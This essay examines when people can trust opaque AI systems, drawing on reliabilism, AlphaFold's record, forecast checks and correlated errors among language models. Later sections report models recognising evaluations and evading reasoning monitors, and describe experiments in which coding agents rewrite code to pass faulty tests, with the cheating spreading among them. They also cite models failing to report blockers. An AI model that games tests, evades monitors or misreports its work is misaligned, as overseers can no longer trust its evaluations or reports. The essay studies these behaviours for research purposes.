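On this view the doctor should ask whether the developer has published what the model is for, how it tested the model and why the tests suit her kind of patient, and whether anyone outside the company has audited it. She doesn't need to know how the model works. But Peters accepts that developers and scientists had not yet agreed on rules for this, and that the existing controls might be weaker than those on human researchers. He and Koskinen might therefore give the doctor similar advice about a model with no serious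 audit, though they would disagree about whether an audit could ever be enough.

### The patient's position

Ross points out that patients have always relied on reasoning they can't follow. A doctor can explain a diagnosis to some extent, but a patient would need something like medical training to judge it fully. Patients trust doctors because medical boards test and license them, and can take the licence away. Ross thinks institutions that certify AI systems might do the same job.

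Ross sets limits on relying on opaque AI, adapting Hardwig's account of when a layperson should defer to an expert. An opaque system is a candidate only if neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the scale required, no transparent system could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. The benefits of success must also outweigh the harm of failure and of leaving the task undone. Ross acknowledges that these conditions would rule out many current uses of opaque AI.

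The case for deferring to an AI model can differ between two places, even when the diagnosis is the same and the model is equally opaque in both. In a city hospital with a hormone specialist down the corridor, a person can make the diagnosis and explain it to the doctor, so there is little case for deferring to the model. In a district with one doctor for 50,000 people, nobody is going to make these diagnoses on the scale required, and without them some patients will die of a treatable disease.

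The comparison with licensing is less convincing. A medical examination tests a small sample of what a doctor needs to know. It works because people who pass have usually also spent years with patients, and because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain the treatment of Addison's disease can almost certainly tell that a patient is unconscious. Nobody can assume the same of a language model, so its pass mark is weaker evidence of abilities the examination didn't test.

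Another difficulty, according to Ross, is that society took a very long time to learn which credentials to trust. Ross suggests measuring an AI system's history in epochs, or passes through the training data, rather than years, because a network may complete a great many. Ross calls such ideas highly speculative, and this one probably fails. Going through the same data a hundred times does not expose a network to a hundred times as many patients, and the people who issue credentials learn nothing from it about whether their methods work.

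A doctor who consults several models also faces a version of the layperson's old problem of choosing between experts. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell calls such systems "pseudoexperts" and notes that most of the terms philosophers use for this problem assume the experts are human.

### A technology for knowing things

Alvarado (2022), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, doubts that people can decide how to treat AI by looking at how they treat technology in general. He argues that AI is above all a technology for improving people's ability to know things, whereas a hammer or a drug changes something in the world. People design AI for inquiry, it works on data, and it performs operations such as prediction and analysis. He thinks this combination sets it apart even from other tools for gaining knowledge.

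Defenders of opaque AI often cite drugs as an example. Alex John London observed in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* replies, in the notes to its published version, that what people accept depends on who is talking to whom. A patient may take a treatment that nobody can explain, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects more than a bare association. It also says in the notes that many patients now expect more too, except in an emergency.

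London's example shows that it can be reasonable to use something without knowing how it works. But aspirin only has to relieve pain, which a trial can measure. The doctor wants a true answer from the model about one patient, and to combine that answer properly with her other beliefs, she needs to know what it is based on. For example, if the model relied only on the sodium and potassium results, she should not count those results again as separate support for its diagnosis.

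Alvarado's category is weaker at showing that AI is new, because the formulas that beat clinical experts in the 1950s were also tools for inquiry that worked on data and made predictions. More usefully, he concludes that if the doctor trusts the model at all, she should trust it only as a source of information, not as she might trust a colleague to care what happens to the patient. He leaves open whether AI should be trusted even as a source of information.

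### Testimony or a reading?

Philosophers call it testimony when a specialist tells a doctor that a patient has Addison's disease. Most of them hold that only people can testify, because testimony requires something like belief, intention or responsibility. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes automatic announcements at railway stations as "fake testimony", but she thinks someone who learns that a machine is announcing the departure times can go on believing them, because the announcement passes on what somebody knows.

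This explanation does not easily apply to the diagnosis. A railway employee knew when the train was due, but before the model answered, perhaps nobody believed that this patient had Addison's disease. The model may have combined things that many people knew into a conclusion that none of them had reached.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, look for a middle position. Ernest Sosa had argued that testimony and instruments both give people knowledge through a regular connection with the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say too many false things for this to be right about testimony. They propose that machines can give "quasi-testimony", which resembles human assertion but differs from it in four ways: machines are not playful or imaginative, follow scripts in a narrow setting, make different kinds of mistakes, and have no moral worth.

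The first two differences largely no longer apply to language models, which write jokes and can move from tax law to Addison's disease in one conversation. The difference in mistakes still matters to the doctor. Freiman and Miller note that a small error in a computer's input can cause a large one in its output, and that automatic checks look for irregular data without testing whether the data make sense. A specialist who read a potassium level of 61 would suspect a missing decimal point. A language model may well flag the value too, but the doctor should check that it does before she relies on it.

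In practice, people often treat AI output as testimony. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, gives the examples of users arguing with chatbots, accepting their corrections and getting annoyed by evasive answers, whereas nobody argues with a thermometer. Petruzella thinks this behaviour commits people to judging AI statements by the standards they apply to speakers.

But people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they are entitled to believe. Freiman and Miller mention an 86-year-old woman who put "please" and "thank you" in her Google searches because she thought a person at the company looked after them. Her politeness gave her no extra reason to believe the results. Similarly, if the model withdraws the diagnosis of Addison's disease after the doctor objects, the withdrawal counts against the diagnosis only if the model is more likely to withdraw a wrong diagnosis than a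 right one.

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, suggests classifying beliefs by how the user treats the answer rather than by what produced it. Someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast reads 1:55 and concludes that it is 1:45. The clock is useful because its error is stable. Users of language models do something similar when they learn that a model regularly mistranslates a technical term and correct it themselves. A doctor who knows that her model suggests rare diseases too readily can read "Addison's disease" as "worth a hormone test", which treats the sentence as an instrument reading. It might be disrespectful to treat a colleague this way, but Iizuka sees no such problem with present AI. Millions of people can also use the same model and tell one another about its regular errors, which is seldom possible with a human adviser.

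When users do take answers at face value, they can still reject the ones that look wrong. Iizuka works out how much this helps. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are true, and b the chance that the user judges any given answer correctly. The chance that an answer she accepts is true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and its user can tell whether an answer is right 90 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the answers she accepts are true. An unreliable source can therefore be valuable to someone with good judgement. Iizuka warns that people may be worse at spotting an AI's errors than a person's, because they learned what to look for by dealing with other people.

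If the model is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor's judgement is still 90 per cent accurate, she will reject about 14 answers in every 100, and roughly two-thirds of those will have been right. Under the formula, a rejected answer is more likely to be wrong than right only if b is greater than a. As models improve, a doctor therefore needs better judgement before her doubts alone are a good reason to dismiss an answer, though they can still be a good reason to order the hormone test.

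## How much can a good track record justify?

If a doctor can't judge a language model's diagnosis herself, her main evidence is how often the model has been right before. Reliabilism is the philosophical theory most favourable to this kind of evidence. It holds that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs.

### Reliabilism, for people and for computers

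Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version of this view in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates it with Arthur, who has premises that prove a conclusion but believes it only because he hopes it is true. His belief is unjustified despite his good evidence, because wishful thinking often produces false beliefs, whereas eyesight, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman required a process to be right well over half the time but gave no exact threshold.

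"Reliable" can mean that a process has in fact produced mostly true beliefs, or that it tends to do so, including in cases that have not come up yet. A process can be reliable in one sense but not the other. Similarly, a fair coin may land heads ten times in a row without being more likely to land heads than tails.

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. He imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. This belief seems to be justified under reliabilism, but BonJour thought it plainly was not.

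In their version for computers, Durán and Formanek avoid Norman's problem by also requiring that a researcher who relies on a simulation be able to give reasons for thinking the checks on it are sound. They admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. Among their four sources of reliability, comparing a program with mathematics and with measurements usually counts for more than expert opinion, since one expert may have odd views.

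Their example of robustness analysis, another of the four, compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One modelled individual people and the other divided the population among small areas. The two gave very similar timings for the epidemic's peak, so that result probably did not depend on the peculiarities of either. Their estimates of how many people would fall ill differed more, by 5 to 10 per cent.

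Past successes support belief in a single new output because they are evidence of a tendency to succeed. Durán and Formanek explain this with Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but if a bad machine made it by luck, there is no reason to expect another. The inference works only if tomorrow's conditions are similar enough, since a machine that has only ever used soft water may clog in a town with hard water.

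Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, which includes accuracy; how well the program incorporates scientific knowledge of its subject; and how well its results stand up to debate and replication by other people. Durán warns against relying on technical performance alone, using the example of a neural network that Wu and Zhang built to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. It sorted about 95 per cent of the photographs correctly, but no theory of crime supports judging people by their faces, and Durán denies that the score justifies believing that anyone is a criminal. If the criminals' photographs had come from a different source than the others, the network could have reached that score by recognising the source, like an X-ray network that responds to a hospital's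 mark.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argued in 2020 that counting right answers is not enough. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then names an innocent person. The mistake hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys thought a single error can be bad enough for people to stop regarding the program as reliable. He called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

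*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts that this is a real problem and illustrates it with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software included parts that had worked well on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal speed produced a number above 32,767, the largest the software could store for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

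Durán's answer depends on whether the error is systematic or a fluke, such as when electrical interference flips a digit in the computer's memory. To find out, he suggests running the program again under the same conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic. If it looks like a fluke, people can attribute it to bad luck and keep relying on the program.

Durán's response to systematic errors depends on what went wrong with the evidence of reliability. Sometimes the evidence was good but conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks during the covid-19 pandemic. Users of face recognition should then stop relying on it until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the program. Sometimes the evidence was of the wrong kind, as with the criminal faces, and users have to replace it when better evidence is available. And sometimes nobody thought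 of the relevant check. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán relies on doctors and other experts to notice such cases and investigate them.

These rules are sensible once an error has come to light, but they are less help to a doctor who wants to know whether a system that has made no serious errors so far is likely to make one. The suggestion about running a program twice also suits older software better than language models, which usually generate words partly at random. If a model recommends a fatal dose in one run out of ten, a second run will probably give a safe dose even though the fault remains in the model.

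Durán concedes that his conditions probably miss some cases. He also worries that abandoning a system after one serious error would do more harm than good, and he is right that few systems, or doctors, could avoid ever making one. A more moderate version of Humphreys's objection is that people should consider how much harm errors do as well as how many there are.

### What 300 tests without an error show

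Suppose a system has passed n tests without an error. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 tests, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A perfect score would be surprising if the error rate were 1 per cent or higher, so statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that it is lower. In general, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 5 per cent. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without an error.

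The calculation assumes that the testers drew their cases at random from those in which people will use the system. Suppose all 300 came from a city hospital, and a fifth of a country doctor's patients are of a kind the hospital never sees. The tests put no limit on the error rate for those patients, so for all they show, the doctor's overall error rate could be as high as

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%.

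This is distribution shift, the problem that pulse oximeters had with darker skin. More tests at the same hospital would hardly help, since even 30,000 would lower the figure only to about 20 per cent.

The 3/n rule also treats every error as equally bad. For example, a system might assess 100,000 patients, of whom 100 have a medical emergency. It gets 1 per cent of the ordinary cases wrong, which wastes 999 appointments, and misses half of the emergencies. If each missed emergency does as much harm as 1,000 wasted appointments, the 50 misses are less than 5 per cent of the errors but do 98 per cent of the harm. If the system missed all 100 emergencies, its accuracy would only fall from 98.95 to 98.90 per cent. A test on 300 random patients would probably not include an emergency.

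Testers can deal with this by collecting 300 emergencies instead of 300 patients, but only for dangers they have thought of. It would also help to distinguish false alarms from missed cases when deciding how reliable a system has to be, as Schmidt and Blatt recommend. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that people can calculate accuracy only afterwards, once they have the right answers. A doctor can't tell directly from the figures whether to rely on the system for the patient in front of her.

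### AlphaFold's record

AlphaFold has one of the best track records of any opaque AI system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape helps explain what the protein does. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years.

The CASP contest has tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years since 1994. The organisers find laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure, and they publish the protein's amino-acid sequence before the structure is public. Competitors submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. Because the competitors haven't seen the results, they can't adjust their methods to fit them.

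Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the 2020 contest, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The measure excludes the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each structure. On 3,144 protein chains that were newer than AlphaFold's training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

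By the 2024 contest there was little room for improvement on single proteins. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) think that the best predictions for most single proteins already agree with experiments as closely as experimental error allows. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, at least one competitor predicted the overall fold correctly for every target. There were 54 targets, counting some parts of proteins separately, so the 3/n rule would put the rate of missed folds below about 6 per cent. But the targets were not a random sample of proteins, and any single method could have done worse than the best attempt on each target.

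AlphaFold also attaches a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each amino acid. The score estimates how well the distances around that amino acid will match an experiment. Jumper and colleagues compared predicted with actual agreement for 10,795 chains, and the line that fitted best was

actual agreement = 0.997 × score − 1.17.

A score of 90 therefore corresponded to an average actual agreement of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so an individual prediction could still be quite far from the line.

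*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) reports how large AlphaFold's errors were at each level of confidence.

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error over 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
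| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The scores are clearly informative, but even among the positions predicted with the highest confidence, one in ten was off by more than 2 ångströms. When experimenters crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the median difference was 0.3 ångströms. Terwilliger and colleagues also examined side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from a protein's backbone. At least 7 per cent of those that AlphaFold predicted with moderate to high confidence clearly conflicted with the X-ray data, compared with 2 per cent for pairs of experimental structures. The predictions were no better for the amino acids that the original researchers had discussed by name. Of these 733, 53 were clearly wrong.

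Whether errors of this size matter depends on the use. Someone comparing distantly related proteins, whose shapes may differ by 2 or 3 ångströms, can often ignore an error of 1.1. Predictions can also help with experiments. *AlphaFold two years on* describes 215 crystal structures that researchers had probably been unable to work out by starting from the shape of a similar protein. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction worked for 208 of them.

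### Where the record runs out

AlphaFold does much worse on fold switchers, proteins in which part of the chain can take two quite different shapes. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold. The combined predictions succeeded for 35 per cent of the fold switchers that were probably in AlphaFold's training data, and the researchers found that some of the successes came from memorising structures in that data.

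*Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a more direct test of distribution shift. Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold2 without proteins' alternative shapes, then tested whether it could predict them. It got 57 per cent right, mostly where the change of shape was small or moderate, but consistently failed on fold switchers whose second shape was missing from its training data. AlphaFold can also go wrong when its training data include a related protein that folds differently. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* gives the example of BCCIP, a human protein linked to cancer, which has two versions with similar sequences but completely different folds.

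AlphaFold's reliability therefore depends on which cases one counts. This is an instance of the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman raise against reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and each description may have a different success rate. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of seeing a computer, which is a case of vision, of vision in good conditions, and of vision in good conditions at this very place and time. Likewise, a biologist could look up AlphaFold's record for all proteins, for single proteins with scores above 90, or for fold switchers.

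A narrower group is usually a better guide to the case at hand, but it contains fewer tested cases. Ten tests without an error are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 26 per cent. Biologists may also not know which group a protein belongs to, since a fold switcher may look like an ordinary protein until someone finds its second shape.

The track record probably also overstates how well AlphaFold does on untested proteins. Researchers can check predictions only for proteins whose structures they manage to determine, and *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* observes that proteins that fold stably and behave well in experiments tend to be the ones AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. AlphaFold's confidence scores partly correct for this by marking hard cases, though the scores are sometimes too low, since some low-scoring regions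 turn out to be mostly right.

CASP's organisers have responded by looking for harder cases. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) lists the areas where they wanted more targets, including antibodies attached to other molecules, RNA and proteins with several shapes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes how a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin ran several prediction programs side by side and chose among their results. The team came first in several categories, including immune complexes, which had been a major weakness of AI methods. First place means its predictions were better than its rivals', but they could still be too inaccurate for designing a drug.

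### Are the predictions knowledge?

Scientists use AlphaFold's predictions of more than 200 million structures, most of which nobody has tested. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that this forces people to give up one of three plausible claims:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
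3. Scientific knowledge can't be something that no human being is able to access.

Nobody knows a general principle that explains how proteins fold. If AlphaFold has learned one, nobody can read it.

Someone who thinks that only experiments can establish a structure would reject the first claim. That view fits Terwilliger and colleagues' advice to treat the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* replies that scientists already use predicted structures in the same way as measured ones, so calling them something less than knowledge makes no practical difference. The paper instead rejects the third claim, arguing that AlphaFold may embody a principle of protein folding and that science as a whole can know this principle even if no scientist does.

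The paper keeps the second claim because it argues that a success rate is not enough for knowledge of a single case. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain of losing, but does not know that the ticket will lose. For the same reason, the paper argues that computational reliabilism is insufficient. It adds that researchers can't apply the usual checks to proteins whose structures are unknown.

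CASP is a stronger test than that last objection suggests, because competitors don't know any of the structures when they make their predictions. The comparison with a lottery is also imperfect, because AlphaFold's scores separate better predictions from worse ones, while nothing about a ticket shows whether it is more likely to win than the others. Still, a position with a score above 90 has about a one in ten chance of being off by more than 2 ångströms. If a one in a million chance of winning stops a ticket holder from knowing that the ticket will lose, then a biologist doesn't know that the predicted position is accurate to within 2 ångströms.

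The evidence of memorisation makes it harder to accept that AlphaFold has learned a general principle of folding, since such a principle should also cover fold switchers. It may have learned something that holds only for most proteins. A biologist can rely on a prediction without deciding whether it is knowledge, if she knows how large the error might be and what the consequences would be.

### Forecasts that face a test every day

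AI weather forecasts are much easier to check than AlphaFold's predictions, because the actual weather is soon known. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. If the model forecasts 31 °C in Madrid tomorrow, the forecast can be compared with a thermometer reading there as a matter of routine, whether or not anyone doubts it. A forecaster who checks forecasts for 1,000 weather stations once a day collects 365,000 comparisons in a year, although these amount to fewer independent tests because forecasts for neighbouring stations tend to be wrong together.

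Forecasters can check stated probabilities in the same way. It should rain on about 30 of every 100 days for which the model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. If an update makes the forecasts worse, forecasters should find out within weeks. A hospital that uses a language model for diagnosis could also track the model's accuracy, but it would have to follow up its patients, and some diagnoses would never be confirmed or ruled out.

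Even daily scores are a poor guide to forecasts of the worst weather. A record-breaking heatwave is hotter than anything in the model's local training data, and such events are too rare for anyone to measure the error rate well. The physics-based model is useful here because the laws it applies also hold in weather that nobody has seen before.

### Systems that can recognise a test

People can usually calibrate a thermometer without worrying that testing it will change how it behaves. Recognising a CASP target would have helped AlphaFold little, since that would not reveal the protein's shape. But a language model may pick up clues that it is being tested and act differently. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model follows rules or admits failure, because recognising the test may be enough for it to do well.

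Ordinary machines can also behave differently when tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on its safety tests, says that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was in an evaluation and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Recognising a test makes it harder to know how much of this improvement will carry over to real workplaces, although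 it does not prove that a model behaves differently in the test.

A model's test record could be very misleading if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks an important rule in 2 per cent of real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, it has about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without breaking the rule. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to 30 per cent. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests will reveal the problem. Developers would have to find it by monitoring real use, much as researchers found Volkswagen's excess pollution by measuring it on the road.

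### Does the system signal its own failures?

A track record is more useful if the system also indicates which answers are doubtful, as AlphaFold does with its scores. General-purpose AI is often worse at this. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, on predicting protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, but they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. OpenAI found a related weakness in its new models, which in two tests were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to report that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work.

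The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often language models guess when they do not know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

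Suppose two models with these rates each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59 per cent of the other 30, which adds about 18 wrong answers, so about 80 per cent of the answers it gives are right. The second guesses on 4 per cent of them, which adds about one wrong answer, so about 98 per cent of its answers are right. Both know the same number of facts, but a user who can't check the answers has much better reason to believe the second model's.

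A low guessing rate is not enough on its own, because a model could achieve it by declining to answer nearly every question. The rate is also measured on questions with known answers, and a model that declines to guess an obscure date may still give a confident diagnosis from evidence too weak to support it. The doctor would need to see how often the model declines to answer on cases like hers, and how often it is right when it answers.

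## Can AI systems check one another as colleagues do?

A doctor who doubts a language model's diagnosis can give the same case to two other models. If all three answer "Addison's disease", she will probably feel more confident, as she would if three specialists agreed. But the more often the models make the same mistakes, the less confidence their agreement should give her.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the most favourable case, in which several judges vote on a question with two possible answers. Each judge is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of judges and approaches 100 per cent.

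Suppose three judges are each independently right 80 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading, a majority of three is right just 35.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

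If the judges' errors are independent, unanimous agreement is even better evidence. When all three of the 80 per cent judges agree, they are right 98.5 per cent of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question and are still right only 80 per cent of the time. The doctor can't tell from three matching answers alone which case applies.

### The effective number of judges

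Most real panels fall somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors. Suppose n judges each estimate a quantity, and the variance of each one's error (a measure of its typical size) is s². The variance of the error in their average is then

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent judges it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal shows that n correlated judges are worth

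n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten judges with r = 0.6 count for 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Recruiting more would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one test, each question had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. On another test, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies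 had made them. When a model graded other models' answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model classified whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and the roughly 94 per cent that Kohli calculated for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

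Some of this correlation may come from differences in how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy enough that every model gets them right, and each model has an independent 60 per cent chance of answering each of the others correctly. Every model is then right 80 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.25, although no model has influenced another. Kohli tried to allow for difficulty and found that it explained at most about a third of the shortfall. Either way, the models' agreement on a hard case is weaker evidence for the doctor.

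Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) examined the answers of 67 models to 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3 per cent. A vote can't pick the right answer if no model has given it, so no voting scheme could have scored above 94.8 per cent.

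But some apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-examined answers marked wrong on physics tests and attributed 63 per cent of them to faults in the tests. Someone should therefore check the key when strong models agree on an answer it rejects.

The correlation between two companies' models can differ greatly from one task to another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. In Kohli's test, a Claude model and a Gemini model were the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60. A panel of models that gives varied answers to one kind of question may not do so for another.

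### Why the mistakes match

Companies train their models on much of the same text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which models may reproduce. Later training removes some common misconceptions. If thousands of web pages repeat an error from one textbook, models from different companies can all learn it. Companies also use similar methods to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and some train new models on text that older models wrote. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that found all three causes at work.

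Some products may have even more in common. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer who bought both to get a second opinion would almost never have seen them disagree on those questions.

Correlation may also rise as models improve, if training removes a model's individual errors faster than those it shares with others, as *Three Ceilings* assumes. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of answers wrong and have half of those errors in common. Later, each gets 10 per cent wrong and they have four-fifths of those errors in common. The second model now catches only a fifth of the first one's errors, down from half. But the proportion of all answers that both get wrong has fallen from 10 to 8 per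 cent, so higher correlation does not necessarily make the results less reliable.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

AI systems that make independent errors at first can lose that independence when they read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of test cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

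When Vaid had agents work alone, only 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' code. An automatic system labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33 per cent of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code which passed the tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

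When an AI reviewer was added, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, since they copied the same cheat more often with the label than without it. Agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no program could pass without cheating, which may be why they copied rejected cheats as well.

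Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated. After three more rounds, cheating on the first problem reached 30 per cent where honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings worked best when they came early. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

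When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid mentions another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But the experiments do show that when six agents write matching programs, one may have made the decision and the other five copied it.

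### Conformity in human groups

People copy one another too. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On their own they almost never got it wrong, but when several actors gave the same wrong answer first, people went along with it about a third of the time. They did so far less often if one actor gave the right answer, much as warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's networks.

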